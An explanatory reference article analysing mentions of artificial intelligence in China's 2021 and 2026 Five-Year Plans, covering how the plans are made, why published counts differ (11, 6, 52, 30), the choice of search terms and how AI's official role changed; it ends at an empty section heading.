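# Mentions of artificial intelligence in China's 14th and 15th Five-Year Plans: from 11 to 52

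## What a Five-Year Plan is and what the newspaper counted

A Five-Year Plan is China's national plan for economic and social development. China has used these plans, with interruptions, since 1953, and the fifteenth covers 2026–2030. On 5 March 2026, when the draft went before the national legislature, the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that it mentioned artificial intelligence 52 times, compared with 11 in the 2021 plan. The significance of these counts depends on what kind of document a plan is, who writes it and who has to act on it.

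The name "Five-Year Plan" can refer to more than one text. In the autumn before a plan begins, the Central Committee of the Communist Party adopts a set of proposals, the Party Recommendations. The following March, the legislature approves a much longer document, the "outline" (纲要). Despite its name, the outline is the full plan. *Outline of the People's Republic of China 14th Five-Year Plan* (2021), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the government gave the same label to the longest and most authoritative versions of earlier plans. The 2021 plan (for 2021–2025) and the 2026 plan (for 2026–2030) are both outlines in this sense.

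The first plans followed a Soviet model. In a command economy, their targets were orders for state-controlled enterprises and farms to produce set amounts of goods such as steel or grain. Planning lapsed between 1963 and 1965 (CGTN, *China unveils final version of 14th Five-Year Plan, long-range goals*, 2021) and continued only intermittently during the Cultural Revolution. Harris writes in *Plenums and Plans in China* (2026) that since the reforms that began in 1979, the plans have become more regular but less prescriptive and less essential to the economy. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute goes further in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), arguing that the plans long ago became "high-level guidance". The treatment of growth supports his view, since neither the 2021 plan nor the 2026 plan fixes an average growth rate for the five years, and the government sets a target each year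 instead.

The 2026 plan still contains some physical quantities, including a grain production capacity of about 725 million tonnes, 110 gigawatts of nuclear power in operation and 500,000 new base stations for an advanced form of 5G. "Guidance" therefore describes the plan's general approach but not every item in it.

### From Party proposals to published text

For decades, China made its plans under a mixture of written rules and custom. The National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature, did not pass a statute on the subject until 12 March 2026, when it adopted the Law on National Development Plans and approved the 2026 plan. According to NPC Observer's *NPC 2026* (2026), the law codifies existing arrangements, so it is a fair guide to how the 2026 plan was made, even though the drafters had finished before it took effect.

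The Party acts first, through Recommendations issued by its Central Committee. According to *Same Strategy, But Different Emphasis* by the political scientist Minxin Pei (2025), work on the latest Recommendations began in late February 2025 under a drafting committee chaired by Xi Jinping, and the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's innermost leadership, met three times to review drafts. The Central Committee adopted the text on 23 October 2025, and the state news agency, Xinhua, published it five days later (*Recommendations of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China*, 2025).

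The State Council, China's cabinet, then organises the drafting of the plan itself. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning ministry, writes it with other ministries. Under the final version of the planning law, reproduced in Changhao Wei's *Law on National Development Plans* (2026), the draft plan goes back to the Party leadership and the State Council before any legislator votes on it. The government also consults the public. A month-long online consultation on the 2026 plan drew more than 3.11 million responses, according to Xinhua's *China adopts law on national development planning* (2026), and in February the premier, Li Qiang, held a symposium in Shandong province to collect opinions on the draft.

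The NPC handles the last stage. Its Financial and Economic Affairs Committee conducts a preliminary review before the annual session. During the session, every delegation examines the draft, the committee reports on the results, and the full assembly votes. The 2026 session ran from 5 to 12 March. On the final day, 2,758 deputies voted in favour and one against, two abstained, and one did not vote (Wei, 2026). Xinhua published the adopted text on 13 March, and MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) confirms the date. In 2021, the assembly voted on the plan on 11 March, and it was published on the 13th. To change a published plan, the State Council must propose the adjustment, the Party leadership must agree to it, and the NPC's Standing Committee must approve it.

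The adopted plan differs slightly from the draft, even though the vote was so lopsided. NPC Observer hosts a copy of the draft, and a notice at the front gives precedence to the version that the NPC adopts and Xinhua publishes. EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, an English translation of the plan, contains small additions that are not in the draft, including one about AI. Its passage on embodied AI, meaning AI that acts through a physical body such as a robot, has a phrase about exploring "physical AI". Another passage, on legislation for new industries, adds a reference to the low-altitude economy, the business of drones and other low-flying aircraft. These additions were most likely made during the session. A word count of the draft may therefore differ slightly from a count of the adopted text.

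### What the 2026 document contains

The 2026 plan has 18 parts and 62 chapters, most of which are divided into sections. The 2021 plan had 19 parts and 65 chapters. The 52 mentions of AI in the 2026 plan are spread across a very long text that also covers steel, shipbuilding, childcare, forests, the armed forces, Hong Kong and the conduct of Party officials.

Sources disagree even on the plans' length. The Star's *China to boost tech self-reliance in next five years* (2026) puts the draft at 135 pages, while a Reuters report carried by GDN Online puts it at 141. Both are probably right. The contents list places the last chapter on page 133, but the numbering starts only after the notice and four pages of contents, so the total depends on whether one uses the printed page numbers or the file's page count. For the 2021 plan, CGTN reported more than 70,000 Chinese characters and Pei more than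 63,000.

The plan's running text, organised into parts, chapters and sections, sets directions in full sentences. Numbered boxes (专栏) within it list projects, technologies or indicators. In the section on new infrastructure, for example, the running text covers in general terms the extension of 5G networks and the building of a national system of computing power, the data-centre capacity on which AI models run. The box that follows lists the 500,000 base stations and the platforms for monitoring and scheduling that computing capacity. A search of the whole file includes the boxes, which a reader who goes through only the chapters can miss.

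Unlike the other boxes, Box 1 is a table of 20 indicators for the plan as a whole, with each indicator's latest value, target and type. Eight are binding (约束性) and twelve are anticipatory (预期性).

Officials must meet the plan's binding indicators, such as number 14, a 17 per cent cut in carbon dioxide emissions per unit of GDP over the five years. Anticipatory indicators are results that the state expects the market to reach. Under number 6, for example, the core industries of the digital economy are to grow from 10.5 per cent of GDP in 2024 to 12.5 per cent by 2030. According to the plan's final chapter, in the EUCLERA translation, the government breaks binding targets down and assigns responsibility for the parts. For anticipatory indicators, it undertakes to create favourable policies, institutions and laws.

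Seven of the eight binding indicators concern the environment, grain and energy, and the eighth is years of schooling. Every indicator under economic development and innovation is anticipatory, and none of the 20 indicators measures AI directly. Indicator 6 comes closest, but AI is only part of what it covers.

### Why people read the wording closely

How often a word appears in the plan matters because the new law gives the plan's wording some force. Under the text that Wei reproduces, ministries and local governments must make policies that fit the plan's directions for industry and for the regions. Central government money goes first to the major tasks, measures and projects that the plan identifies, so a local official who wants funds for a data centre has a better case if the plan names data centres. The NDRC's yearly plans must include the plan's main indicators, and superiors are to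 treat its implementation as an important reference when they judge how well regions and departments have done their duty.

Provinces must also send their draft plans to the national planners for alignment. Zhou Guangquan, a deputy director of the NPC's Constitution and Law Committee whose views appear in China Policy's *Two Sessions*, expects this hierarchy to curb local deviations. Reporters at the Securities Times, a Chinese financial daily, found more than 1,400 occurrences of 人工智能 ("artificial intelligence") in the plans of 31 provincial-level governments, or about 45 per plan, according to The Paper's *超1400次高频提及，地方“十五五”规划点题人工智能* (2026). National wording may not be the only cause of the frequent mentions, since provinces have their own reasons to attract the AI industry.

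Companies read plans for the same signals. Ginger Cheng, chief executive of the bank DBS China, told the state news agency Xinhua that the plan serves as a "metronome" for the bank's strategy (*China approves 2026-2030 blueprint, maps out high-quality path toward modernization*, 2026).

Analysts outside China have fewer other sources to go on, and they commonly count words. Pei counted "national security" in the Party Recommendations and found it seven times in the proposals for the 2016–2020 plan, 15 times in those for the 2021 plan and 17 times in those for the 2026 plan. He called the count a "crude measure". Such a count can miss changes in the tasks a document sets. The number rose only slightly between the last two documents, but on a closer reading Pei concluded that the emphasis on security had grown a good deal, because the newer text contained tasks that the older one lacked, such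 as countering foreign sanctions.

Results can also fall short of a plan's wording or exceed it. Ben Murphy, CSET's translation manager, writes in the DigiChina forum that the 2026 plan is "long on aspirations and short on specifics". In the same forum Jeremy Wallace, a China scholar at Johns Hopkins University, recalls that Chinese plans for clean energy have tended to promise too little, as when the country added some 950 gigawatts of solar capacity during the years of the 2021 plan, far more than the plan had led anyone to expect. A plan is good evidence of what the leadership wants its officials to attend to, but much weaker as a forecast.

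### The count of 5 March 2026

The South China Morning Post published its article on the day the session opened, and the Malaysian daily The Star reprinted it as *China's five-year plan emphasises 'orderly' AI development amid global tech volatility*. The adopted text did not yet exist, so the reporters worked from a draft. In a single sentence, the article reports 52 mentions of artificial intelligence "throughout the document", compared with 11 in the 2021 plan. It does not explain how the mentions were counted, including which word the reporters searched for, in which language, and whether they included the boxes and the contents list.

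The reporters' one explanation for the increase was that Beijing wants to be self-reliant in a technology of great geopolitical and economic importance. They did not claim that AI had become the foundation of the whole economy. That is closer to the view of Triolo, who sees AI as having gone from one priority sector among many to "the organizing logic for a broad industrial transformation".

The count was a minor part of the article. After noting that the draft raised AI Plus, the national programme to apply AI across industry, services, science and government, to a top priority, the article dealt mostly with safety and order. It described plans for technical standards and ethical guidelines, firmer rules on who owns AI-generated content, and a clearer division of rights and duties among AI developers, operators and users. It also reported a planned system for managing AI risks over a product's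 "full life-cycle", with safety monitoring and emergency response, and covered passages on AI in the state's own security work and on a global organisation for cooperation on AI.

The total of 52 measures how much attention the plan gives AI, and some of that attention is to its risks. A mention of AI in a sentence about containing those risks counts the same as a mention in a sentence about putting AI into factories.

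Reuters reported the same day, in an article carried by GDN Online, that the new plan had more than 50 mentions. That is consistent with the Post's total but doesn't show how either newsroom counted. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, also counted 52 mentions in the 2026 plan, but six in the 2021 plan, compared with the Post's 11. By his count, mentions rose almost ninefold rather than nearly fivefold.

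## How the mentions are counted and why the totals differ

The South China Morning Post and Martin Chorzempa count the same number of mentions in the 2026 plan but different numbers in the 2021 plan. AI Safety in China, a newsletter about Chinese work on AI risk, has a different count from theirs for the 2026 plan.

| Who counted | 2021 plan | 2026 plan | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| South China Morning Post | 11 | 52 | 4.7 |
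| Martin Chorzempa | 6 | 52 | 8.7 |
| AI Safety in China | – | 30 | – |

The totals probably differ mostly because some counts include the text in boxes and others don't. A hand recount of the Chinese texts for this reference gives 52 mentions for the 2026 draft with its boxes and 30 without them. The boxes may also explain why one count of the 2021 plan gives 11 and another gives 6, though the evidence for this is less complete.

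### The 2026 plan: 52 with the boxes, 30 without

In the recount, each occurrence of 人工智能 ("artificial intelligence") counts once, whether it appears in a sentence, a heading or a box label. This includes occurrences within longer terms such as 人工智能+ (AI Plus) and 通用人工智能 (artificial general intelligence).

By this rule, the draft hosted by NPC Observer has 30 mentions in its running text and 22 in its boxes. No part or chapter title includes the word, so the table of contents adds no mentions. The total of 52 matches that of the newspaper, which also worked from a draft, so its reporters almost certainly searched for 人工智能 and included the boxes.

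A text search cannot reach the boxes in some copies of the adopted text, the Chinese government's *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要*, probably because the boxes are pictures. This explains the newsletter's figure. In one such copy, on the website of the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, the running text has 30 mentions. Someone who searches a copy like this gets no warning that the 22 mentions in the boxes are missing.

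The mentions are very unevenly distributed over the plan's 18 parts.

| Part of the 2026 draft | Running text | Boxes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| III. Science, technology and talent | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| IV. Digital China | 23 | 17 | 40 |
| V. Domestic market | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| VII. Opening up and foreign relations | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| XI. Population, education and health | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| XII. Jobs, incomes and welfare | 1 | 1 | 2 |
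| The other twelve parts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole plan | 30 | 22 | 52 |

Part Four fills six of the draft's 135 numbered pages and contains 77 per cent of the mentions. Its short introduction has one mention. Chapter 12, on computing power, models and data, has five; chapter 13, on applications, has nine; and chapter 14, on rules and international cooperation, has eight. The other 17, a third of all the mentions in the plan, are in Box 10, which lists the tasks of AI Plus and takes up less than a page.

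Outside Part Four, the term is rare. In the running text, it appears once each in chapters 8, 11, 17, 22, 23, 24 and 41, on topics including university courses, public procurement and Belt and Road cooperation. The remaining five mentions are in boxes on frontier science, education and employment.

Twelve parts of the plan do not contain the term "artificial intelligence". They include the opening part, which sets out the plan's guiding principles and main goals, and the parts on industry, agriculture, culture, the environment, national security and defence. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI has become the foundation of the whole economy, although some of these parts discuss AI under other names.

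### The draft and the adopted text

The draft and the Chinese government's adopted version each mention AI 30 times in the running text, in the same places and with the same surrounding wording. The legislature's session did change neighbouring passages. In the section on international digital cooperation, "mobile payments" became "digital payments", and chapter 51, on national security, gained a phrase about strengthening security work through technology.

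The adopted plan may have 53 mentions rather than 52, because EUCLERA's translation includes a phrase about "physical AI". The phrase is in neither the draft nor the adopted running text, so it must have been added in a box. It counts as another mention if the Chinese wording is 物理人工智能, but not if the drafters used a shorter term without 人工. Both totals assume that the session changed nothing else about AI in the boxes.

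Chinese has no spaces between words, so a PDF can break a line in the middle of a term, and some search software then misses it. The draft splits 人工智能 once, in chapter 14, with 人工 on one line and 智能 on the next. The university's copy of the adopted text splits it twice, in the introduction to Part Four and in chapter 17. A search that can't match across lines would therefore find 51 mentions in the draft and 28 in that copy. Reuters' "more than 50" fits either 51 or 52.

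### The 2021 plan: 11 or six

The boxes could also explain the two different counts for the 2021 plan. The newspaper may have counted the whole document and found 11 mentions, while Chorzempa may have counted six in a copy with only the running text. If so, the plan has six mentions in its running text and five in its boxes.

The first 19 of the plan's 65 chapters support the hypothesis. The running text of the Chinese government's *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十四个五年规划和 2035 年远景目标纲要* mentions artificial intelligence five times there: twice in chapter 4, on the state's scientific institutions and research programmes, twice in chapter 15, on the digital economy, and once in chapter 18, in a passage on network security. One more mention in the remaining 46 chapters would bring the running text's total to six.

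The position of the boxes also fits this explanation. The copy of the plan on a transport ministry website has no searchable boxes, and two of the gaps they leave are next to passages on AI, one after the paragraph on frontier research in chapter 4 and the other at the end of chapter 15. In the 2026 draft, the box after the equivalent paragraph mentions AI three times, so the 2021 boxes probably mention it too.

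Six may instead be the total for the whole 2021 plan, including the boxes. The boxes and 46 chapters of running text would then together contain only one mention, and the newspaper's 11 would be a mistake or the result of a different search word. That is possible but seems less likely. Chorzempa may also have searched an English translation, where the number depends on the translator. The split into six and five remains a hypothesis until someone counts the 2021 boxes and the later chapters by the same rule.

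If this is right, Chorzempa compared the 2026 plan, including its boxes, with the 2021 plan without them. The almost ninefold increase would be partly due to the boxes missing from the file he searched.

### How large the increase is

A fair ratio compares the same kind of text in both plans. If the newspaper's 11 is correct, the ratio for running text and boxes together is 52/11, or 4.7. For running text alone it is 30/6, or 5.0, if the 2021 figure is six. For boxes alone it would be 22/5, or 4.4.

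The running-text ratio has limits even without the hypothesis. The 2021 running text has at least five mentions, so the ratio cannot exceed 30/5, or 6.0, which rules out a ninefold rise. If 11 is the correct total for the whole 2021 plan, its running text has at most 11 mentions, so the ratio is at least 30/11, or about 2.7.

The totals also depend on length, because a longer document has more room for any word. The usual correction is to count mentions per 10,000 characters, which is 10,000 × *n* / *L*, where *n* is the number of mentions and *L* is the length of the text in characters. For the 2021 plan, CGTN reports a length of roughly 70,000 characters and Pei roughly 63,000. For the 2026 draft, the length must be estimated from the page layout. A full page of running text has about 23 lines of 29 characters. After deductions for maps, headings and half-empty pages, the document has about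 75,000 characters, plus or minus 5,000.

If the 2021 plan has 70,000 characters, its 11 mentions of artificial intelligence come to 1.6 per 10,000 characters. If the 2026 draft has 75,000, its 52 mentions come to 6.9 per 10,000, or 4.4 times the earlier density. Other plausible lengths give a ratio between 3.7 and 4.7, so the new plan's greater length explains little of the increase.

The opening parts of the two plans allow a stricter comparison because the recount covers them completely. Parts One to Five of each plan deal with the same five subjects, though in a different order. The figures below are for running text only.

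| Subject of the part | 2021 plan | 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Opening, principles and goals | 0 | 0 |
| Science and innovation | 2 | 2 |
| Industry and infrastructure | 0 | 0 |
| Domestic market | 0 | 1 |
| Digital China | 3 | 23 |
| All five | 5 | 26 |

The ratio for all five parts is 5.2, close to the other like-for-like figures, but nearly all of the increase comes from the part on Digital China, where mentions rose from three to 23. That part is about 3,000 characters long in both plans, so its density rose from roughly 10 to roughly 77 mentions per 10,000 characters. The number of mentions did not change in the running text on science and innovation, where the 2021 plan treated AI as a frontier technology.

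The number of chapters that mention AI grew much more slowly than the number of mentions. In these five parts, AI appears in three of 18 chapters in the 2021 plan and six of 17 in the 2026 plan. Three of those six are the chapters of Digital China. The growth thus comes mostly from one part of the plan, which is now largely about AI, and only secondarily from the word spreading to new policy fields.

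### Whether other technology words rose as well

The rise would mean less if the drafters had written more about technology in general. Other words from the same field can serve as controls, so the next table compares four words in the running text of the same five parts, including headings.

| Word | 2021 plan | 2026 plan | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 人工智能 (artificial intelligence) | 5 | 26 | 5.2 |
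| 量子 (quantum) | 6 | 2 | 0.3 |
| 数据 (data) | 45 | 52 | 1.2 |
| 算力 (computing power) | 1 | 18 | 18 |

In 2021, these parts mentioned quantum technology slightly more often than AI. In the 2026 draft, they mention AI 26 times and quantum technology twice. This comparison overstates the decline of quantum technology because much of that subject is now in the boxes. They mention 量子 (quantum) eight times, including five in the box on frontier science, so a search of the running text alone would miss four-fifths of the draft's mentions.

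Data is the better control because it was already a central topic in 2021. The word, counted here with compounds such as "big data" and "database", became only slightly more frequent. So the drafters did not use digital terms much more often overall. They kept the part on digital development at about the same length, still wrote about data, and gave AI and computing power much of the space that other digital topics had occupied.

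Mentions of computing power rose even faster than mentions of AI, from one to 18. One more mention in 2021 would have halved that ratio, but the increase itself is hardly in doubt. Thirteen of the 18 are in one section of chapter 12, including its heading. That section covers the data centres that the AI programme needs, but the term 人工智能 does not occur in it, so counting only that term misses this part of the same policy.

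### What a different search word would find

Chinese officials have several ways to write about AI without using its full name. The most common is 智能, which means "intelligence" or "intelligent" and often corresponds to the English "smart". It occurs about 55 times outside the full term, 人工智能, in the draft hosted by NPC Observer. Searching for 智能 instead of 人工智能 would therefore roughly double the total, to a little over 100.

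Many of the additional hits concern AI. Five are 具身智能 (embodied AI), and others refer to self-driving vehicles, surgical robots or software tutors. But the broader search also picks up the terms for smart grids, smart homes and smart terminals, which contain the same two characters (智能). These technologies may use a lot of AI or hardly any.

The choice matters most for Part Two, on industry and infrastructure, which uses 智能 about 20 times but never 人工智能. The plan names "intelligent" as one of three directions for industry, along with greener production and closer integration between sectors. Counting only the full term would wrongly suggest that this part has nothing to do with AI.

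Part Fifteen, on defence, also does not contain 人工智能 but uses 智能 three times: in the integration of mechanised, information-based and intelligent development, in unmanned intelligent combat forces, and in an intelligent military system. The total of 52 therefore leaves out the plan's references to military uses of AI.

A newer term, 数智, is short for "digital" and "intelligent", and English versions translate it as "digital-intelligent". The draft uses it about 25 times, not counting the list of contents, for things as varied as factory upgrades, health services and personnel files. The first 19 chapters of the 2021 plan, which include all of its Digital China part, do not use it. Because the word covers both ordinary digitisation and AI, it makes mentions of AI harder to count separately.

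Searches for narrower terms can also give wrong counts. The draft twice mentions AI agents (智能体), which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. A text search for 智能体 finds three matches because the same characters appear in 人工智能体验中心 ("AI experience centre"), where 智能 ends the word for AI and 体 begins the word for experience.

Counting in English leaves these decisions to the translator. The draft twice uses 智能原生, without 人工, for "AI-native" products. It also has four instances of 智算, literally "intelligent computing", which a translator may render as "AI computing". With five mentions of embodied AI and two of AI agents, 13 expressions could reasonably become "AI" in English. A faithful translation might therefore contain 52 to 65 mentions, even if the translator adds no repetitions for style. A search for the full phrase "artificial intelligence" could find far fewer than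 52, since many translators switch to the abbreviation after the first use.

人工智能 remains the best single search word for a comparison over time because it is unambiguous and both plans use it. But counting it alone understates the presence of AI in the parts of the 2026 plan that tend to use other terms.

### What one mention is worth

Even a perfect count gives every mention the same weight. Chapter 23 lists AI, between green development and the digital economy, as one of eight fields for cooperation with Belt and Road countries, and deleting it would change little. By contrast, one mention in chapter 14 introduces the entire life-cycle system for managing AI risks.

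Box titles and item labels also inflate the count. The title of Box 10 and all six of its item labels contain the name AI Plus, and the first item in the box on frontier science is labeled "artificial intelligence". Without these eight headings, the draft would have 44 mentions and the same policies. The last item of Box 10, on global cooperation, uses the term four times in three lines, once in its label and three times in the names of bodies that China wants to set up.

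The boxes, which list projects and specific tasks, take up roughly a sixth of the draft's pages and contain 42 per cent of its mentions of AI. The count of 30 excludes them. It is a sound measure of how often the plan's general statements of direction refer to AI, but the count for the whole plan is 52.

Counting words is most useful for finding where to read. The totals point to Part Four, and within it to Box 10, and show that the running text on science has as many mentions as before. They don't show how much money backs a sentence, whether an official must act on it, or whether the drafters chose the word because a programme with that name already existed. AI Plus, for example, accounts for nine of the 52 mentions, and the 2021 plan could not have used the name because the programme came later.

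## AI in the 2021 plan: one frontier technology among several

The 2021 plan names artificial intelligence six times in its running text, excluding the boxes, which matches Martin Chorzempa's count. The sixth mention is in chapter 57, on the armed forces.

In five of the six passages, AI is one item in a list.

| Place in the running text | Listed with | Task | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapter 4, section 1 | Quantum information, photonics and micro-nano electronics, network communications, biomedicine, modern energy systems | Set up national laboratories | Research frontier |
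| Chapter 4, section 2 | Quantum information, integrated circuits, life and health, brain science, biological breeding, aerospace, deep earth and deep sea | Run major national science projects | Research frontier |
| Chapter 15, section 1 | High-end chips, operating systems, sensors | Make breakthroughs in key AI algorithms | Research frontier |
| Chapter 15, section 2 | Big data, blockchain, cloud computing, network security | Build up new digital industries | Digital industry |
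| Chapter 18, section 3 | No list | Speed up work on AI security technology | Security |
| Chapter 57 | Oceans, air and space, cyberspace, biology, new energy, quantum technology | Coordinate military and civilian development | Research frontier, shared with the armed forces |

### A field of research

Chapter 4 opens the part on innovation, and its first section covers the state's own research institutions. The government promises to reorganise the existing state key laboratories and to set up "a group of national laboratories" (一批国家实验室) to lead the rest of the research system. The new laboratories are to cover six fields, with quantum information listed first and AI fourth.

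In the next section, AI comes first in a list of eight "frontier fields" (前沿领域) in which the state will run major science and technology projects. The Chinese government's *Outline of the 14th Five-Year Plan (2021-2025)*, an official English version, calls these projects "pioneering and strategic". AI comes before quantum information in this list but after it in the earlier one, so the order is poor evidence of how the drafters ranked the two fields.

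The same paragraph has a second list, of fields in which the state will concentrate its resources to meet "urgent and long-term needs". It covers new infectious diseases, biosafety, medicine and medical equipment, key components and basic materials, and oil and gas exploration, but not AI. AI is also missing from chapter 1, where the drafters review the technical achievements of the previous five years and mention crewed spaceflight, lunar exploration, deep-sea engineering, supercomputing, quantum information, high-speed trains and large aircraft.

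The state meant to steer this research closely. The introduction to chapter 4 calls for a "new whole-nation system" (新型举国体制), in which the government brings together institutes, companies and money to develop chosen technologies. The official English version uses a much milder phrase, "strengthening institutional support on a national level". The plan called for national spending on research and development to grow by more than 7 per cent a year, with over 8 per cent of it going to basic research, but it doesn't break down either figure by field or specify how much of the effort should go to AI.

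Chapter 15, on the digital economy, has a narrower research task covering "key AI algorithms" (人工智能关键算法), high-end chips, operating systems and sensors. Researchers are to make breakthroughs in theory, basic algorithms, equipment and materials, and to improve the results through repeated use. The drafters also encourage companies to publish their source code and hardware designs. They list quantum computing, quantum communication, neural chips and DNA storage separately, as technologies to prepare for. Grouping AI algorithms with products that already had large markets suggests that the drafters saw AI as closer to everyday use than quantum computing, though still in need of development.

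### One of five digital industries

AI appears as an industry only once, in the second section of chapter 15. There the government promises to "foster and expand" five "emerging digital industries" (新兴数字产业): AI, big data, blockchain, cloud computing and network security. It also plans to raise the level of three older industries: communications equipment, core electronic components and key software.

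The section's heading uses the term 数字产业化 ("digital industrialisation"), which means turning digital technology into industries of its own. The next section covers 产业数字化 ("industrial digitalisation"), which means bringing digital technology into existing industries. The drafters put AI in the first of these sections and left it out of the second.

If the plan had treated AI as a tool for the whole economy, that second section would have been the natural place for it. The section covers product design, manufacturing, management and customer service, and it mentions industrial internet platforms, flexible manufacturing, smart logistics, new forms of retail and smart farming. Data is to drive the change by "empowering" (赋能) the whole industrial chain.

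Chapter 9, where the government picks the industries it expects to drive future growth, also gives AI little prominence. It names nine "strategic emerging industries", from biotechnology to marine equipment, whose combined output was to exceed 17 per cent of GDP. AI isn't one of the nine, though it presumably falls under "new-generation information technology". The chapter also lists six "future industries", starting with brain-inspired intelligence (类脑智能), a branch of AI research modelled on how the brain works.

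### Security and defence

Chapter 18 contains a single 12-character clause on AI security, 加快人工智能安全技术创新 ("speed up innovation in AI security technology"). This could mean either technology that makes AI systems secure or AI technology that protects other systems. The neighbouring clauses, on network-security research and the competitiveness of the network-security industry, don't clarify which is meant. The word 安全 also covers both safety and security.

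On either reading, the clause sets a task for engineers and companies. It puts no duty on AI developers or operators, and it doesn't mention accidents, misuse or emergency response.

The drafters wanted rules for some applications of AI, but the plan does not suggest that AI as such needs a system of rules. An earlier section of chapter 18 proposes regulatory frameworks for driverless vehicles, which depend on AI, and for online medicine, financial technology and smart delivery. It also proposes better rules for ethical review.

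In chapter 57, AI is one of seven fields in which the government wants to coordinate military and civilian development. The two sides are to share research facilities and adapt each other's results. The previous chapter calls for faster development of "intelligent" weapons (智能化武器装备) but does not use the full term for AI. The 2026 plan's part on defence does not use the full term either, so the term disappeared from at least one policy field even though total mentions rose.

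### Digitalisation as the general driver

The general-purpose technology at the centre of the 2021 plan's economic programme was digital technology as a whole, rather than AI specifically. Part Five is called 加快数字化发展 建设数字中国, which CSET translates as "Accelerate digitalization-based development and construct a digital China". Its introduction sets the aim of using "digital transformation" (数字化转型) to drive change in production, daily life and government.

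Chapter 15, on the economy, promises the "deep integration" of digital technology with the real economy, the part that produces goods and services, to create a "new engine" (新引擎) of growth. The drafters see China's advantages as its huge amounts of data and the many settings in which to use them. Chapter 16 covers digitalisation in society, with online classrooms, internet hospitals, smart courts and digital villages. Chapter 17 covers government, where officials are to share data between departments, move their systems to the cloud and use large-scale, frequently updated data to forecast problems.

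Digitalisation is the subject of Part Five, but AI has no comparable position in the plan. It could be removed from all five lists and every sentence would still make sense, with the remaining fields and tasks unchanged. By late 2025, official language had changed enough that Xinhuanet's *实体经济和数字经济深度融合发展报告（2025）* (2025) called AI the "core driving force" (核心驱动力) of the digital economy.

The targets follow the same pattern. One of the plan's main indicators was the share of GDP from the core industries of the digital economy, which was to rise from 7.8 per cent in 2020 to 10 per cent in 2025. The share had reached 10.5 per cent by 2024, according to the baseline in the 2026 plan, so China passed the target a year early.

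That success is weak evidence of progress in AI, because the core industries include telecommunications, electronics, software and internet services, and the indicator could have risen without any contribution from AI. The Chinese government also set a target for 56 per cent of users to adopt 5G. The plan's running text has no numerical target for AI, whether for research spending, output or use. CSET notes that the plan has relatively few quantitative targets, which makes the lack of one for AI less significant, but the drafters did include targets for 5G and strategic emerging industries.

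### How well "technology sector" fits

The label "technology sector" literally fits only one of the six passages, the one on digital industries. "Frontier technology" is more accurate, because four of the others concern research and the fifth concerns security technology. The larger point behind the "technology sector" label is better supported, because the government never asks a factory, hospital, school or farm in the running text to use AI under that name.

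It does ask them to become "intelligent" (智能) or "smart" (智慧), and some of these requests are specific:

- **Manufacturing:** Chapter 8 calls for model factories with intelligent manufacturing and for technical standards to go with them. It also lists robots among the industries to develop.
- **Farming:** Chapter 23 includes research on intelligent farm machinery, along with "smart agriculture".
- **Cities:** Chapter 16 promotes "urban data brains" (城市数据大脑), platforms that bring a city's data together to help run it.
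- **Workplace safety:** Chapter 54 provides for robots to replace people in dangerous jobs.
- **Policing:** Chapter 55 calls for an intelligent big-data platform for the police.

These passages weaken the case for the label, since many such systems use AI for tasks like recognising images or predicting demand. But they don't refute it, because an "intelligent" factory need not use AI, and the drafters tend to credit the improvement to something else. For example, Chapter 15 proposes pilot projects in smart transport, logistics, energy and healthcare in the same paragraph that lists AI as an industry, but presents them together with new uses for 5G.

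The strongest counterexample is the name of a programme in the section on existing industries, 上云用数赋智, which means roughly "move to the cloud, use data, add intelligence". The last element surely includes AI, and the programme is meant for whole supply chains. But intelligence comes after cloud computing and data, as one step in a company's digitalisation. The 2021 plan aimed for many of the results that AI could bring to other industries, but it did not yet name the policy for achieving them after AI.

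### The AI plan of 2017

AI had a modest place in the 2021 plan, but the Chinese government had already set out broader ambitions for it in a specialised national programme. In July 2017 the State Council issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (新一代人工智能发展规划). In it the government called AI a "strategic technology" that would lead the future, and described it as moving every field of the economy and society from digital and networked systems to intelligent ones. The drafters of the 2021 plan made no claim that broad for AI.

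The 2017 programme also led to research projects with uses well outside the technology sector. In 2020, China's Ministry of Science and Technology issued a call for proposals, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020年度项目申报指南*, that set aside about 560 million yuan for 22 research tasks. Its stated purpose was to advance AI and achieve its "deep integration" (深度融合) with the economy and society, a phrase the 2021 plan also uses for digital technology. One of the call's four areas was applications that promote economic and social development. The others were theory, general-purpose technology, and sensing and chips.

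For the following year, China's Ministry of Science and Technology (2021) planned 534 million yuan for 21 tasks and added a separate area for the use of AI in social governance. Two tasks concerned farming: a platform to give farmers expert knowledge and a system to diagnose and prevent diseases in livestock and poultry.

These projects are better evidence against the "technology sector" label than anything in the 2021 plan's running text, because they funded particular uses of AI outside the digital industries. The state's contribution for 2021 was small, at about $82 million in a country whose GDP had passed 100 trillion yuan. The ministry required participants in most application projects to raise at least two yuan for every yuan from the central government, and at least four for the two farming tasks.

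## How the official wording changed between the two plans

The 2021 plan treated AI mainly as a field of research. By March 2026 the Chinese government had a national programme for using AI, with its own targets. The 2026 plan took much of its language for that programme from documents that the premier, the State Council and the Party leadership had issued over the previous two years.

| Date | Speaker or issuing body | New wording | Closest earlier wording |
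|---|---|---|---|
| 5 March 2024 | Premier Li Qiang, government work report | AI Plus | AI as one of five digital industries |
| 5 March 2025 | Li Qiang, government work report | Large models, AI phones and computers, embodied AI | AI Plus without named products |
| 25 April 2025 | Xi Jinping, Politburo study session | Monitoring, risk warning and emergency response for AI | "AI security technology" |
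| 26 August 2025 | State Council, AI Plus opinions | Intelligent economy and intelligent society | Digital economy and digital society |
| 23 October 2025 | Central Committee, Party Recommendations | AI "empowers" every trade | Data "empowers" the industrial chain |
| 5 March 2026 | Li Qiang, government work report | "New form of the intelligent economy" | "Digital economy" as the heading above AI Plus |

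Chinese officials seldom withdraw a phrase, so most of the earlier wording stayed in use beside the new.

### From a name to a list of products

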